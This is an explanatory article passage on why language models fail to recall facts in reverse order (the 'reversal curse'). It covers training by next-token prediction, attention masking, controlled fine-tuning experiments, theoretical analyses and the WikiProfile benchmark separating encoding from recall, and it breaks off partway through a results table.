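# How the order of reasoning changes which facts a language model can reach

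## Facts in a language model, and three kinds of order

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and produces likely next words. It can state many facts without a document or search tool supplying them. These facts are called its parametric knowledge because they can only come from the network's trained parameters, or weights. The model can't always retrieve them. It may answer a question about a fact in one direction but fail in the other, or fail when a user asks outright but succeed after writing a few related sentences. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

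To explain this, we need to know a little about how a model learns and how it computes an answer. Researchers also use "order" to mean several different things, so we need to distinguish them.

### Learning by predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies two models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and gives the example of the name Pietro Mennea, which is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A model also produces names in pieces, so to answer "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" it has to start with something like "Mary", which begins a very large number of other names.

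In pretraining, the main phase of learning, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to whichever token actually comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace a model's knowledge of both language and the world to this one exercise. Formally, the model learns the probability of a text as a product of steps from left to right:

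P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a right-to-left product is just as valid in probability theory as a left-to-right one. The practical reasons it gives for the usual left-to-right order are that people read that way and that one model can then score texts of any length. It also notes that the different directions may not be equally easy to learn.

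The choice has a consequence for facts. Suppose a training sentence names A and then B. Training on it raises P(B | A), the probability of B after A. The reverse probability does follow from Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(A) · P(B | A) / Σ P(A′) · P(B | A′),

where the sum runs over every name A′ that might have stood in A's place. But a network that receives B does not work through that sum. It outputs whatever its weights yield for the token after B, and the training sentence gave that prediction no direct push. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) states the problem generally: a model that depends heavily on the order of its training predictions will struggle to retrieve earlier material from later material. How far real models do depend on it is an empirical matter.

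Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and everything a user supplies is context, which the network processes afresh each time. Berglund and colleagues note that a model such as GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context. The failure with Tom Cruise therefore concerns facts that exist only in the weights, not the model's grasp of how mothers and sons are related. A commenter in the online discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* objected to saying that a model "read its corpus", because training changes the weights without leaving anything like a memory of having read. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, draws the same contrast by describing a stored fact as a standing disposition, which has an effect only when the right input triggers it.

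### One pass through the network

Most of the models in this research are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, gives the standard account of the design. The network first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines models ranging from 32 layers and around 7 billion weights to 80 layers and 70 billion weights.

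Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer adds to this vector in two steps and does not replace it:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at any point in the stack is the original token vector plus everything the layers below have added.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position. The head compares one position's query with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a mixture of the values in those proportions. The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Barez and colleagues associate the MLPs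 with retrieving facts, but Geva and colleagues found that attention heads also often hold links between subjects and their attributes.

Beckmann illustrates the division of labour with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There an MLP combines the two names into a single representation of the person, and the weights that respond to that representation add associated facts, such as that he plays basketball. Another head copies this information to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". The example is idealised, but it shows how a pattern built from the input triggers an association in the weights during recall.

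*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that an attention head at a given position reads only from that position and earlier ones. A mask enforces this by setting the match score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, training would be pointless, because each position could copy the token it was supposed to predict. *Sightline* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another. (Some hybrid models also have state-space layers, which do so by other means.) A later word therefore cannot change the vectors at an earlier one.

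Within a single pass, information travels forwards along the text and upwards through the layers, never back down. The model produces probabilities for the next token at the top layer of the last position. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the new position, where the token enters at the bottom layer. In an ordinary transformer, lower layers can use a result from a higher layer only if it is fed back in this way.

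### Facts, questions and hops

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines the subject as the entity that appears first in the source text. A direct question gives the subject and asks for the object, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" A reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject, as in "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" If the source text named Pfeiffer first, she would be the subject, and the direct and reverse questions would swap.

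Reversing a fact properly means inverting its relation, which swapping the words on either side of "is" may not do. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the forward fact as ARB and the reverse as BR⁻¹A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The inverse of "mother" is "child", and a mother may have several children, so a reverse question can have several right answers even when the direct question has only one. Calderon and colleagues checked their questions with a search engine and removed any fact that was ambiguous in either direction.

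They also distinguish between encoding a fact and recalling it, which an ordinary test score combines. A model has encoded a fact if it can complete the fact when shown text like the text it learned it from. This definition is based on behaviour and makes no claim about particular weights. A model recalls an encoded fact when it produces the fact in answer to a question, rather than picking it from a list.

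A hop is a step from one entity to a related one. Biran and colleagues use the phrase "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", which takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the phrase doesn't mention, is the bridge entity. In "Who is the mother of the actor who played Maverick in Top Gun?" the bridge entity is Tom Cruise. "In what year was Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son born?" also runs through Cruise but reaches him by a reverse hop, so a model that gets it wrong may have failed because of the reverse direction or because it had to combine two hops.

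A model can try to combine two facts through latent reasoning, which happens inside the network with no intermediate text, or through written reasoning, which is text it produces before its answer. The literature also calls written reasoning chain of thought, a scratchpad or thinking.

### Three kinds of order

The Tom Cruise example concerns the order in which training text stated a fact. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. They suspect that the training text seldom put the parent first. This is plausible, because people write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother far more often than the other way round, but the researchers had no access to GPT-4's training data and call the conclusion tentative. A user cannot change the order of the training text after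 the model is trained.

A question also has an internal order, which is easy to confuse with its direction. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Whose son is Tom Cruise?" are worded differently, but both give the son and ask for the mother, so both are direct. *DiffER* (2026) tested a similar contrast on diffusion language models, which fill in gaps across a text instead of writing from left to right. Accuracy was nearly perfect on questions worded as in training ("Who is A's parent?") but dropped considerably when the wording was reversed ("Whose child is A?"). Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests across 13 models and found no significant effect of phrasing. Both findings can be right, because Calderon and colleagues tested a different kind of model and a milder change than swapping "parent" for "child", comparing wording close to the source with more natural wording.

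The order of a prompt's parts can greatly affect accuracy when the answer depends on text that the user supplies. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3 per cent with the passage first and 54.5 per cent with the passage after the question and options, nearly the same as with no passage. The mask explains most of this difference. When the options come before the passage, their vectors cannot reflect anything in it, so the options can be compared with the passage only at the final position. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from reading it, accuracy fell to 42.5 per cent. In models whose positions read in both directions, the gap between the two orders almost vanished.

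Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, worked around the same restriction by sending every prompt twice, so that the second copy could draw on the whole of the first. With written reasoning off, this significantly improved results in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

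These experiments mostly concern material in the context, so they provide little evidence about how well a model can recall who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, but the same mechanism applies. In "Who is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer?", the vectors at her name can depend on the word "son" because the network has already read it. They can't in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer: who is her son?", where "son" comes after her name. Both are still reverse questions, since they name the mother and ask for the son.

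The order in which a model writes before it answers also affects which facts it can recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared models with written reasoning switched on and off and found that reasoning improved recall even for single-hop questions, which have no steps to break down. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model might list some actors and write down each one's mother. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" states the fact in its likely training order. Once the model has written that sentence, the fact is in its context and is easy to reverse. An explanation written after the answer can't help in this way, because the model has already computed the answer.

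The Pfeiffer pair still illustrates the distinctions well, but it is a poor test of a current model. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a course page on the reversal curse, says that newer models probably answer the Pfeiffer question correctly. It hints that the reason is the date of the original study, because models developed since then may have been trained on text about the study that includes the question and its answer.

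### What each explanation predicts

On the first view, a model stores a fact only in the order the training text gave it. A model that fails the reverse question should then assign "Tom Cruise" no higher probability than a random name, however the user words the question. It should reach the answer only by starting from Tom Cruise.

The second view is that the weights contain the fact but only some questions reach it. If so, the same model should show signs of the fact elsewhere, by completing a sentence like the original, picking the right name from a list, or producing the name after writing related facts.

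According to the third view, by the time the network has found the bridge entity, it has too few layers left to look up the second fact. If so, failures should occur mainly on two-hop questions whose separate hops the model answers correctly. Many of these failures should disappear when the model writes the bridge entity down, because the network then processes the written token from the first layer. This view would not explain a failure on a one-hop question such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

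## First view: a fact is stored only in the order in which it was read

If training stores a fact only in the order in which it was read, a model that learns "A is B" should be no better at recalling that B is A. Real facts are a poor test of this because a large training corpus probably states many of them in both orders. Berglund and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 invent people and achievements, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". No existing text mentioned Barrington, so the researchers could choose whether her name or her work came first in the training text.

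### Invented people

They taught these facts to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new text. The data had three parts, with thirty facts in each. One part always put the name before the description, another always put the description first, and the third stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents. They included the third part because the model might learn from it that facts come in both orders and apply that pattern to the other sixty. Every fact appeared in thirty paraphrases per order, all of which kept that order.

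The researchers then tested the sixty one-way facts with prompts that had not appeared in training, ten per fact. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in the training text | Direct question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 per cent is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

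A model that scores zero could still have learned a link from the film to Barrington that was too weak to produce her name. To check, the researchers used facts the model had seen only with the name first. They gave it the description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. The twelve results are not independent, because every run used the same thirty facts, but they show no sign of a weak link.

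It matters that the random name came from the same data, because fine-tuning on a name can make a model more likely to produce it after any prompt, even an unrelated one. In an online discussion of the work, a commenter mentioned a post that seemed to show a model learning the reverse direction after fine-tuning on facts about Tom Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues replied that the post had used only one name, so the training might have made the model more likely to output "Tom Cruise" whatever the prompt.

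The log-probabilities also count against another objection from the same discussion, that a model may be right to be cautious about reversing sentences because doing so can make them false, as when "a white horse is a horse" becomes "a horse is a white horse". Berglund and colleagues pointed out that a sentence joining two names is evidence that they are related, so even a cautious model should make each name at least a little more likely when the other appears. Their models showed no such increase.

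The researchers also varied the learning rate and batch size, repeated the test on Llama-7b, an open model from Meta, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, but none of these changes helped either. With the larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 answered 99.9 per cent of direct questions about the description-first facts and none of the reverse ones.

The same models could almost always reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. The prompt contained three worked examples and a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Across the four sizes of GPT-3, accuracy was 100 per cent in seven of eight tests and 96.7 per cent in the other. Even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, could therefore identify the film's director from the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports the view that storage depends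 on reading order. It uses controlled experiments on data built from knowledge graphs to separate the order of the training text from the model's grasp of inverse relations, and attributes the failure to reverse trained facts mainly to order. When the training data contained both orders, direct and reverse accuracy became nearly identical.

### Real parents and reversed instructions

The celebrity test, which produced the Tom Cruise example, is better known than the test on invented people but is weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, the film database, and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each parent, they then asked GPT-4 ten times to name a child, because it might name a sibling of the celebrity. It named the celebrity at least once for 33 per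 cent of the pairs.

The test therefore used only pairs for which GPT-4 already knew the parent. Its score on the direct question is 100 per cent by construction, and the test could not have found a case where it knew the child from the parent but not the parent from the child. Selection alone doesn't explain a reverse score as low as 33 per cent. If GPT-4 had been equally good in both directions, it should have answered about 79 per cent of these pairs in reverse, or more, because the selection favours families it knows about.

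The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The people on the list are famous in their own right, while many of their parents are known only through them. A parent's name may be a poor cue because it is rare in the training text, regardless of where it falls in the sentence. Berglund and colleagues also considered whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. They tested the original Llama models, which had no such training, and found that these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. They later agreed that Tom Cruise was a poor choice of example, after a commenter noted that people refer to his mother by different names.

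In their last experiment, the researchers returned to controlled data and used instructions instead of facts. In one dataset, each instruction gave a question and then the answer the model should give. In the other, the answer came first: "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>." Each dataset had 1,100 question-and-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included a worked example, so that the model could learn to follow the instruction. The other 100 were for testing. The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes, and all of them scored above 80 per cent on the test questions when the instruction had put the question first and below 7 per cent when it had put the answer first.

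Seven per cent is more than a model would get by picking trained answers at random. Berglund and colleagues say this is because the answers are related in meaning to their questions, so a model can sometimes succeed with an answer it learned for a similar question. The experiment extends the finding beyond names and descriptions, and shows that a thousand worked examples did not teach the models to use an instruction in reverse.

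### Models trained from scratch

All of this evidence from controlled data comes from fine-tuning, which adds a few facts to a network that is already trained. Facts learned in pretraining might be easier to recall in reverse order. A 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, cited by Berglund and colleagues, estimated how much individual training documents affected the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt contained A and the output was B, documents with A before B had far more influence than documents with B before A. The reversed documents seemed to help only by making the words of B more likely in general. Similarly, when the models translated English to Mandarin, documents with the Mandarin first had little effect. However, the method depends on several approximations, and the models were private.

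Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, took a more direct approach and trained their own models from scratch. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name, then gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, one per sentence. The researchers then trained the models on questions about half of the people, which gave some or all of these details and asked for the name. Finally, they tested the models with the same kinds of question about the other half, who had appeared in the training data only in their biographies.

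Accuracy was close to zero, even on the easiest task, in which the question gave all six details and the model had to supply only the person's first name, out of 400 possibilities. Mixing the questions in with the biographies from the start, instead of adding them afterward, made no real difference. Writing five versions of each biography, replacing GPT-2's design with Llama's or Mistral's, and moving to larger models and up to five million people didn't help either.

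To confirm that order was the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to the second sentence, the third sentence or the end. Accuracy improved when some details came before the name.

In another of their variations, every sentence began with the person's full name. The birth date in one sentence therefore came before the name in the next, yet reverse accuracy stayed near zero. This is probably because the name had already appeared at the top of the biography, so the network could predict it by copying it from the context and never had to learn to get from the birth date to the name. If so, stating a fact in the reverse order helps with the reverse question only when the network has to use B to predict A.

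Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on the novels of Jane Austen. These are a better natural test than celebrity parents because we know the order of the sentences in a novel, even though we still don't know the training data. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time.

Most people can't recite a novel backwards either, so the researchers added common four-character Chinese idioms with a character missing. They estimated that someone with a middle-school education could supply the first character more than 80 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had great difficulty with these reverse tasks too. GPT-4 did better with the Bible, where it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with the resulting number. Each step follows an order found in the training text,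 since verse numbers appear both before and after the verses.

### One step of training

The mathematics of left-to-right prediction suggests why the reverse link should be missing. For two names, the left-to-right product and the right-to-left one must be equal:

p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

A network's outputs need not obey this rule, because nothing forces its predictions in the two directions to agree. Training on text that reads "A B" reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

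loss = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

The term p(A | B) does not appear in this loss, so a network could minimize the loss and still have any value for p(A | B).

For example, suppose a very small model has a vocabulary of four names and predicts the next name from the current one alone. Its weights form a table with a row for each current name and a column for each possible next name. To turn a row into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by the sum of the results. All the entries start at zero, so the model first gives each name a probability of 0.25, whatever the current name is.

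Now train it on the text "Cruise Pfeiffer". To keep things simple, leave out the term for the first name and consider only the loss for the second, −log p(Pfeiffer | Cruise), which starts at log 4, or about 1.39. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For an entry in the Cruise row, it is the probability the model now gives to that column's name, minus 1 if the name is the correct one. That comes to 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for Pfeiffer and 0.25 for each of the others. Training moves the weights against the gradient. With a step size of 1, the table becomes:

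| Current name | Next: Cruise | Next: Pfeiffer | Next: Hanks | Next: Streep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −0.25 | **+0.75** | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pfeiffer | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Streep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Pfeiffer after Cruise is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.48. A second step on the same text raises it to about 0.65, and further steps move it towards 1. The probability of Cruise after Pfeiffer remains 0.25 after any number of steps. The model never used the Pfeiffer row to make its prediction, so the gradient for that row is exactly zero.

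A real network does not keep a separate row for every name. It represents tokens as vectors and uses the same weights for all of them, so a step that strengthens one link might spill over into another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the ‘Reversal Curse’ via Training Dynamics*, analyse a model that allows for this. Each token has a fixed vector, and the score for y coming after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights. Training on "x y" with step size η adds ηx(y − ȳ)ᵀ to Θ, where ȳ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Putting this change back into the two scores gives:

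change in the score for y after x = η (x·x) ((y − ȳ)·y)

change in the score for x after y = η (y·x) ((y − ȳ)·x)

Training changes the trained direction because x·x, the product of a vector with itself, is about 1 here. It barely changes the reverse direction because y·x measures how much two different vectors overlap, and two random vectors with many entries hardly overlap. The four-name table is the special case in which the overlap is exactly zero. The argument could fail if a network's vectors for Cruise and Pfeiffer overlapped a good deal, because training would then change both directions.

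Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation for full-sized models. Training on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A so that it includes information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B to include information about A as well, but the update is "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B.

### What Zhu and colleagues proved

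Zhu and colleagues turn this reasoning into two theorems. The one for the matrix model uses a vocabulary of m tokens with random vectors of length d. The training data contain a number of pairs in both orders and one pair, x₁ and y₁, in a single order. With high probability, training can make the loss on these data arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing reversal stays high. For large enough d, that loss can stay arbitrarily close to log(m/2), which corresponds to a probability of about 2/m for the right answer, twice what blind guessing would give. Training on the other pairs in both orders does not teach the model to reverse this one. The result also covers a pretrained model that learns new pairs, if its predictions on those pairs start out close to guessing.

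The assumptions are strong. Every text is two tokens long, and the vectors never change. The formal condition on d includes the factor 10⁶m², which exceeds a million billion for a vocabulary of m = 50,000 tokens, while the largest models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained used vectors of length 1,280. However, Zhu and colleagues found in their own experiments that d needed to grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

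The other theorem concerns a one-layer transformer trained on three-token texts, "A → B" or "B ← A", where A and B are entities and the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Each entity belongs to only one pair, and the weights start at zero. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above 1/M in the reverse direction, where M is the size of the vocabulary.

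The proof also assumes that the last token, here the arrow, does not attend to itself, so the prediction depends only on the entity. Such a network works as a lookup table and cannot learn that one arrow is the inverse of the other. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a deeper network could learn that rule and apply it to new facts.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style network on 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in one order only. After 3,000 passes through the data, it had learned the training texts almost perfectly, but it did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing reversals. When the researchers gave it a single entity, the scores for its partner were large for every direction that had occurred in training and close to zero for the missing ones.

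This is good evidence that depth alone doesn't solve the problem, at least in a small artificial language, but it doesn't show that transformers can't reverse facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the training data and proved that even a one-layer transformer can then reverse facts. A pretrained model with a billion parameters reached about 50 per cent on reversal.

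Making the loss symmetric, so that training on "A B" also trains "B A", is a possible fix with a drawback. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

### From two names to any order

A passage of D tokens can be predicted in D! (D × (D − 1) × … × 1) orders, and each order splits the probability of the whole passage differently. *The Factorization Curse* defines the general problem as a model giving a passage one probability when predicting it in the training order and another when predicting it in some other order. The reversal curse is the simplest case, in which two names can come in only two orders.

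The wider definition also covers failures that don't look like reversing a sentence. Suppose a model learns a list of footballers in which each name comes before the player's position, nationality and record. It may recite every entry correctly and still invent an answer when a user asks for a player of a certain nationality who plays in a certain position. To answer, the model must predict the name from the attributes, which training on the list didn't teach it to do.

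If the order of prediction causes the problem, a model trained to predict in every order should not have it. The researchers tested this by masking a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to almost all, and training a network to fill the gaps from the rest. On an artificial task with pairs of keys and values, an ordinary left-to-right model scored 100 per cent in the trained direction and zero in reverse, while the masked model scored 100 per cent in both. On biographies of the kind that Allen-Zhu and Li devised, the left-to-right model scored zero when asked for a full name given a birth date, and the masked model scored 68 per cent.

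For a more realistic test they built WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages. They picked out relations in which one entity appears before the other in the passage, and wrote a direct and a reverse question for each. A passage about the Italian financier Agostino Magliani, for example, gives "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and "Who was born in Laurino?" The models trained on all the passages and on 80 per cent of the questions in both directions, and the researchers tested them on the rest:

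| Model | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 21% | 5.2% |
| Small left-to-right model, trained from scratch | 14% | 4.3% |
| Small masked model, trained from scratch | 11% | 7.9% |

The results fit the theory: both left-to-right models did much worse in reverse, and the small masked model beat a model seventy times its size on reverse questions. But the masked model's advantage over its left-to-right counterpart was under four percentage points, and it was worse on direct questions. The researchers do not count its result as a success, and suggest that learning to predict in every order is harder and may need larger models.

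Some of the reverse questions are also unfair to a model with wider knowledge. The researchers removed questions with more than one answer in their dataset, but some of those left have several correct answers in the world. For example, many people hold the title of Grand Ayatollah, but WikiReversal accepts only one answer to "Who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah?" A small model trained only on these passages has no other candidates, whereas Mistral may have learned several, so part of Mistral's low reverse score could come from the questions.

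Mistral's accuracy on reverse questions was about 5 per cent near the start of fine-tuning and about the same at the end, so training on passages that stated the facts in one order did almost nothing to help it answer questions in the other. The researchers suggest that Mistral could answer those few questions because its original training text had stated some of the facts in the reverse order.

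## Second view: the fact is stored, but only some questions reach it

Models also fail direct questions, sometimes even when they can recite the sentence that contains the answer. On the second view, such a model stores the fact in its weights, but the question does not reach it. Many reverse questions could fail for the same reason.

### Text a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li produced this failure with the same method as their reversal experiments, but asked only direct questions. In *Knowledge Storage and Extraction*, they trained a small model on one biography per person, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. Each question gave the person's name, which came first in the biography, and asked for one of six details, as in "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"

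The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, and when reading one it predicted the first token of each detail more than 99 per cent of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, accounted for more than half of that score. A model over five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

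More varied training text raised accuracy. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Rewording without shuffling gave 41 per cent, and five shuffles of the same sentences gave 70 per cent. Mixing the questions into the training text from the start gave 86.6 per cent with a single biography per person.

Varying some people's biographies even helped the model answer questions about people whose own biographies did not vary. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

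The unvaried model may not have stored the facts in a form any question could reach. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. As the model read an unvaried biography, the probe could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name. After varied training, the probe could identify nearly all of the details before the biography had stated any of them. The unvaried model could recite the fact, but it seems to have learned only that a particular run of dates, cities and universities leads to "Meta Platforms", without the link between Anya Forger and that employer that it needed to answer the question.

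Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that later fine-tuning may never make such memorised text usable. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found an exception. They had eight language models memorise pairs of subjects and objects joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them on a small set of meaningful prompts. The models could then retrieve what they had memorised when given such prompts. The results may differ because these pairs tied each object directly to its subject, whereas in the biographies four other details stood between a person's name and employer.

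### How WikiProfile separates encoding from recall

Calderon and colleagues measured how often leading models fail to recall facts they have encoded. They define encoding by a model's behaviour because they had no access to the weights or training data of most of these models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, with ten tasks for each fact.

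Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and ran the search-engine check for ambiguity. The researchers then examined 237 of the remaining facts by hand, because four leading models had all failed at least one question about each, and removed 43 of them.

One fact comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band. According to the page, three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten tasks divide as follows:

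- Two test encoding. One gives the model the page's text up to Paterson's name and asks it to continue. The other gives similar text and then asks for the bassist, because a model trained to answer questions may continue a passage in some other reasonable way.
- Four test recall without the page. Two ask for Paterson and two ask for the band, with one question in each pair worded like the source and the other worded more naturally.
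- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without it. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. The score for a question q leaves out answers that were too vague to grade or that avoided the question:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model passes a question if its score, g(q), is above 0.5. If it gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four that the grader could not use, it scores 0.75 and passes.

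Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. They test recall with and without written reasoning, but they test encoding only without it, so that the model cannot work out the missing words from other facts.

### The five profiles

These tests sort facts into five profiles. The table illustrates each profile with the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. The model behaviour in these examples is hypothetical, but the percentages are the measured shares of WikiProfile facts in each profile for Google's Gemini-3-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google.

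| Profile | What a model might do with the Oasis fact | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the page and answers all four questions without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning | Completes the page, but needs to write about the band's early years before it can name Oasis from the club | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Completes the page, but cannot name Oasis from the club even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
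| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the page or answer all the questions, even with reasoning | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the page, but works out the answers from other facts about Manchester bands and clubs | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 98.1 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 95.3 per cent. Without written reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent. With reasoning, these figures fell to 11 and 12 per cent. Recall failures made up 87 per cent of the facts that Gemini-3-Pro still did not know and three quarters of those that GPT-5 still did not know.

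In the Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. The larger models had stored many more facts but could not recall a large share of them.

The cut-off of 0.5 is a choice, so Calderon and colleagues tried several others. Even at 0.99, the leading models had encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10 per cent of facts were known only with reasoning.

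However, the high encoding rates apply to a favourable set of facts. The researchers chose Wikipedia because developers almost certainly train models on it, and they wanted facts that even small models might have encoded. A model that has encoded 98 per cent of WikiProfile may have encoded far less of an obscure report or a local newspaper.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Rare facts seem to be the clearest case of stored knowledge that is hard to reach. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4 per cent of the popular facts and 90.7 per cent of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 77.8 per cent of the encoded popular facts but only 52.9 per cent of the encoded rare ones.

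Most of GPT-5's failures on rare facts are failures of recall. Out of 100 rare facts, it had not encoded about 9 and had encoded but could not directly recall about 43. The researchers also conclude that rare facts are mainly a recall problem, because the gap between popular and rare facts is about 25 percentage points for recall and 8 for encoding. But encoding scores are close to 100 per cent, which leaves little room for a gap in percentage points. Measured by failure rates, rarity affects encoding more than recall. GPT-5 was nearly six times as likely to lack a rare fact as a popular one, but only about twice as likely to fail to recall it once encoded.

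The direction of the question also mattered. All but one of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts in reverse. The table gives results for four of them. A fact counts only if the model passed both wordings of the question, and the last two columns include facts recalled either with or without reasoning:

| Model | Direct, no reasoning | Reverse, no reasoning | Direct, either way | Reverse, either way |
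|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.9% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
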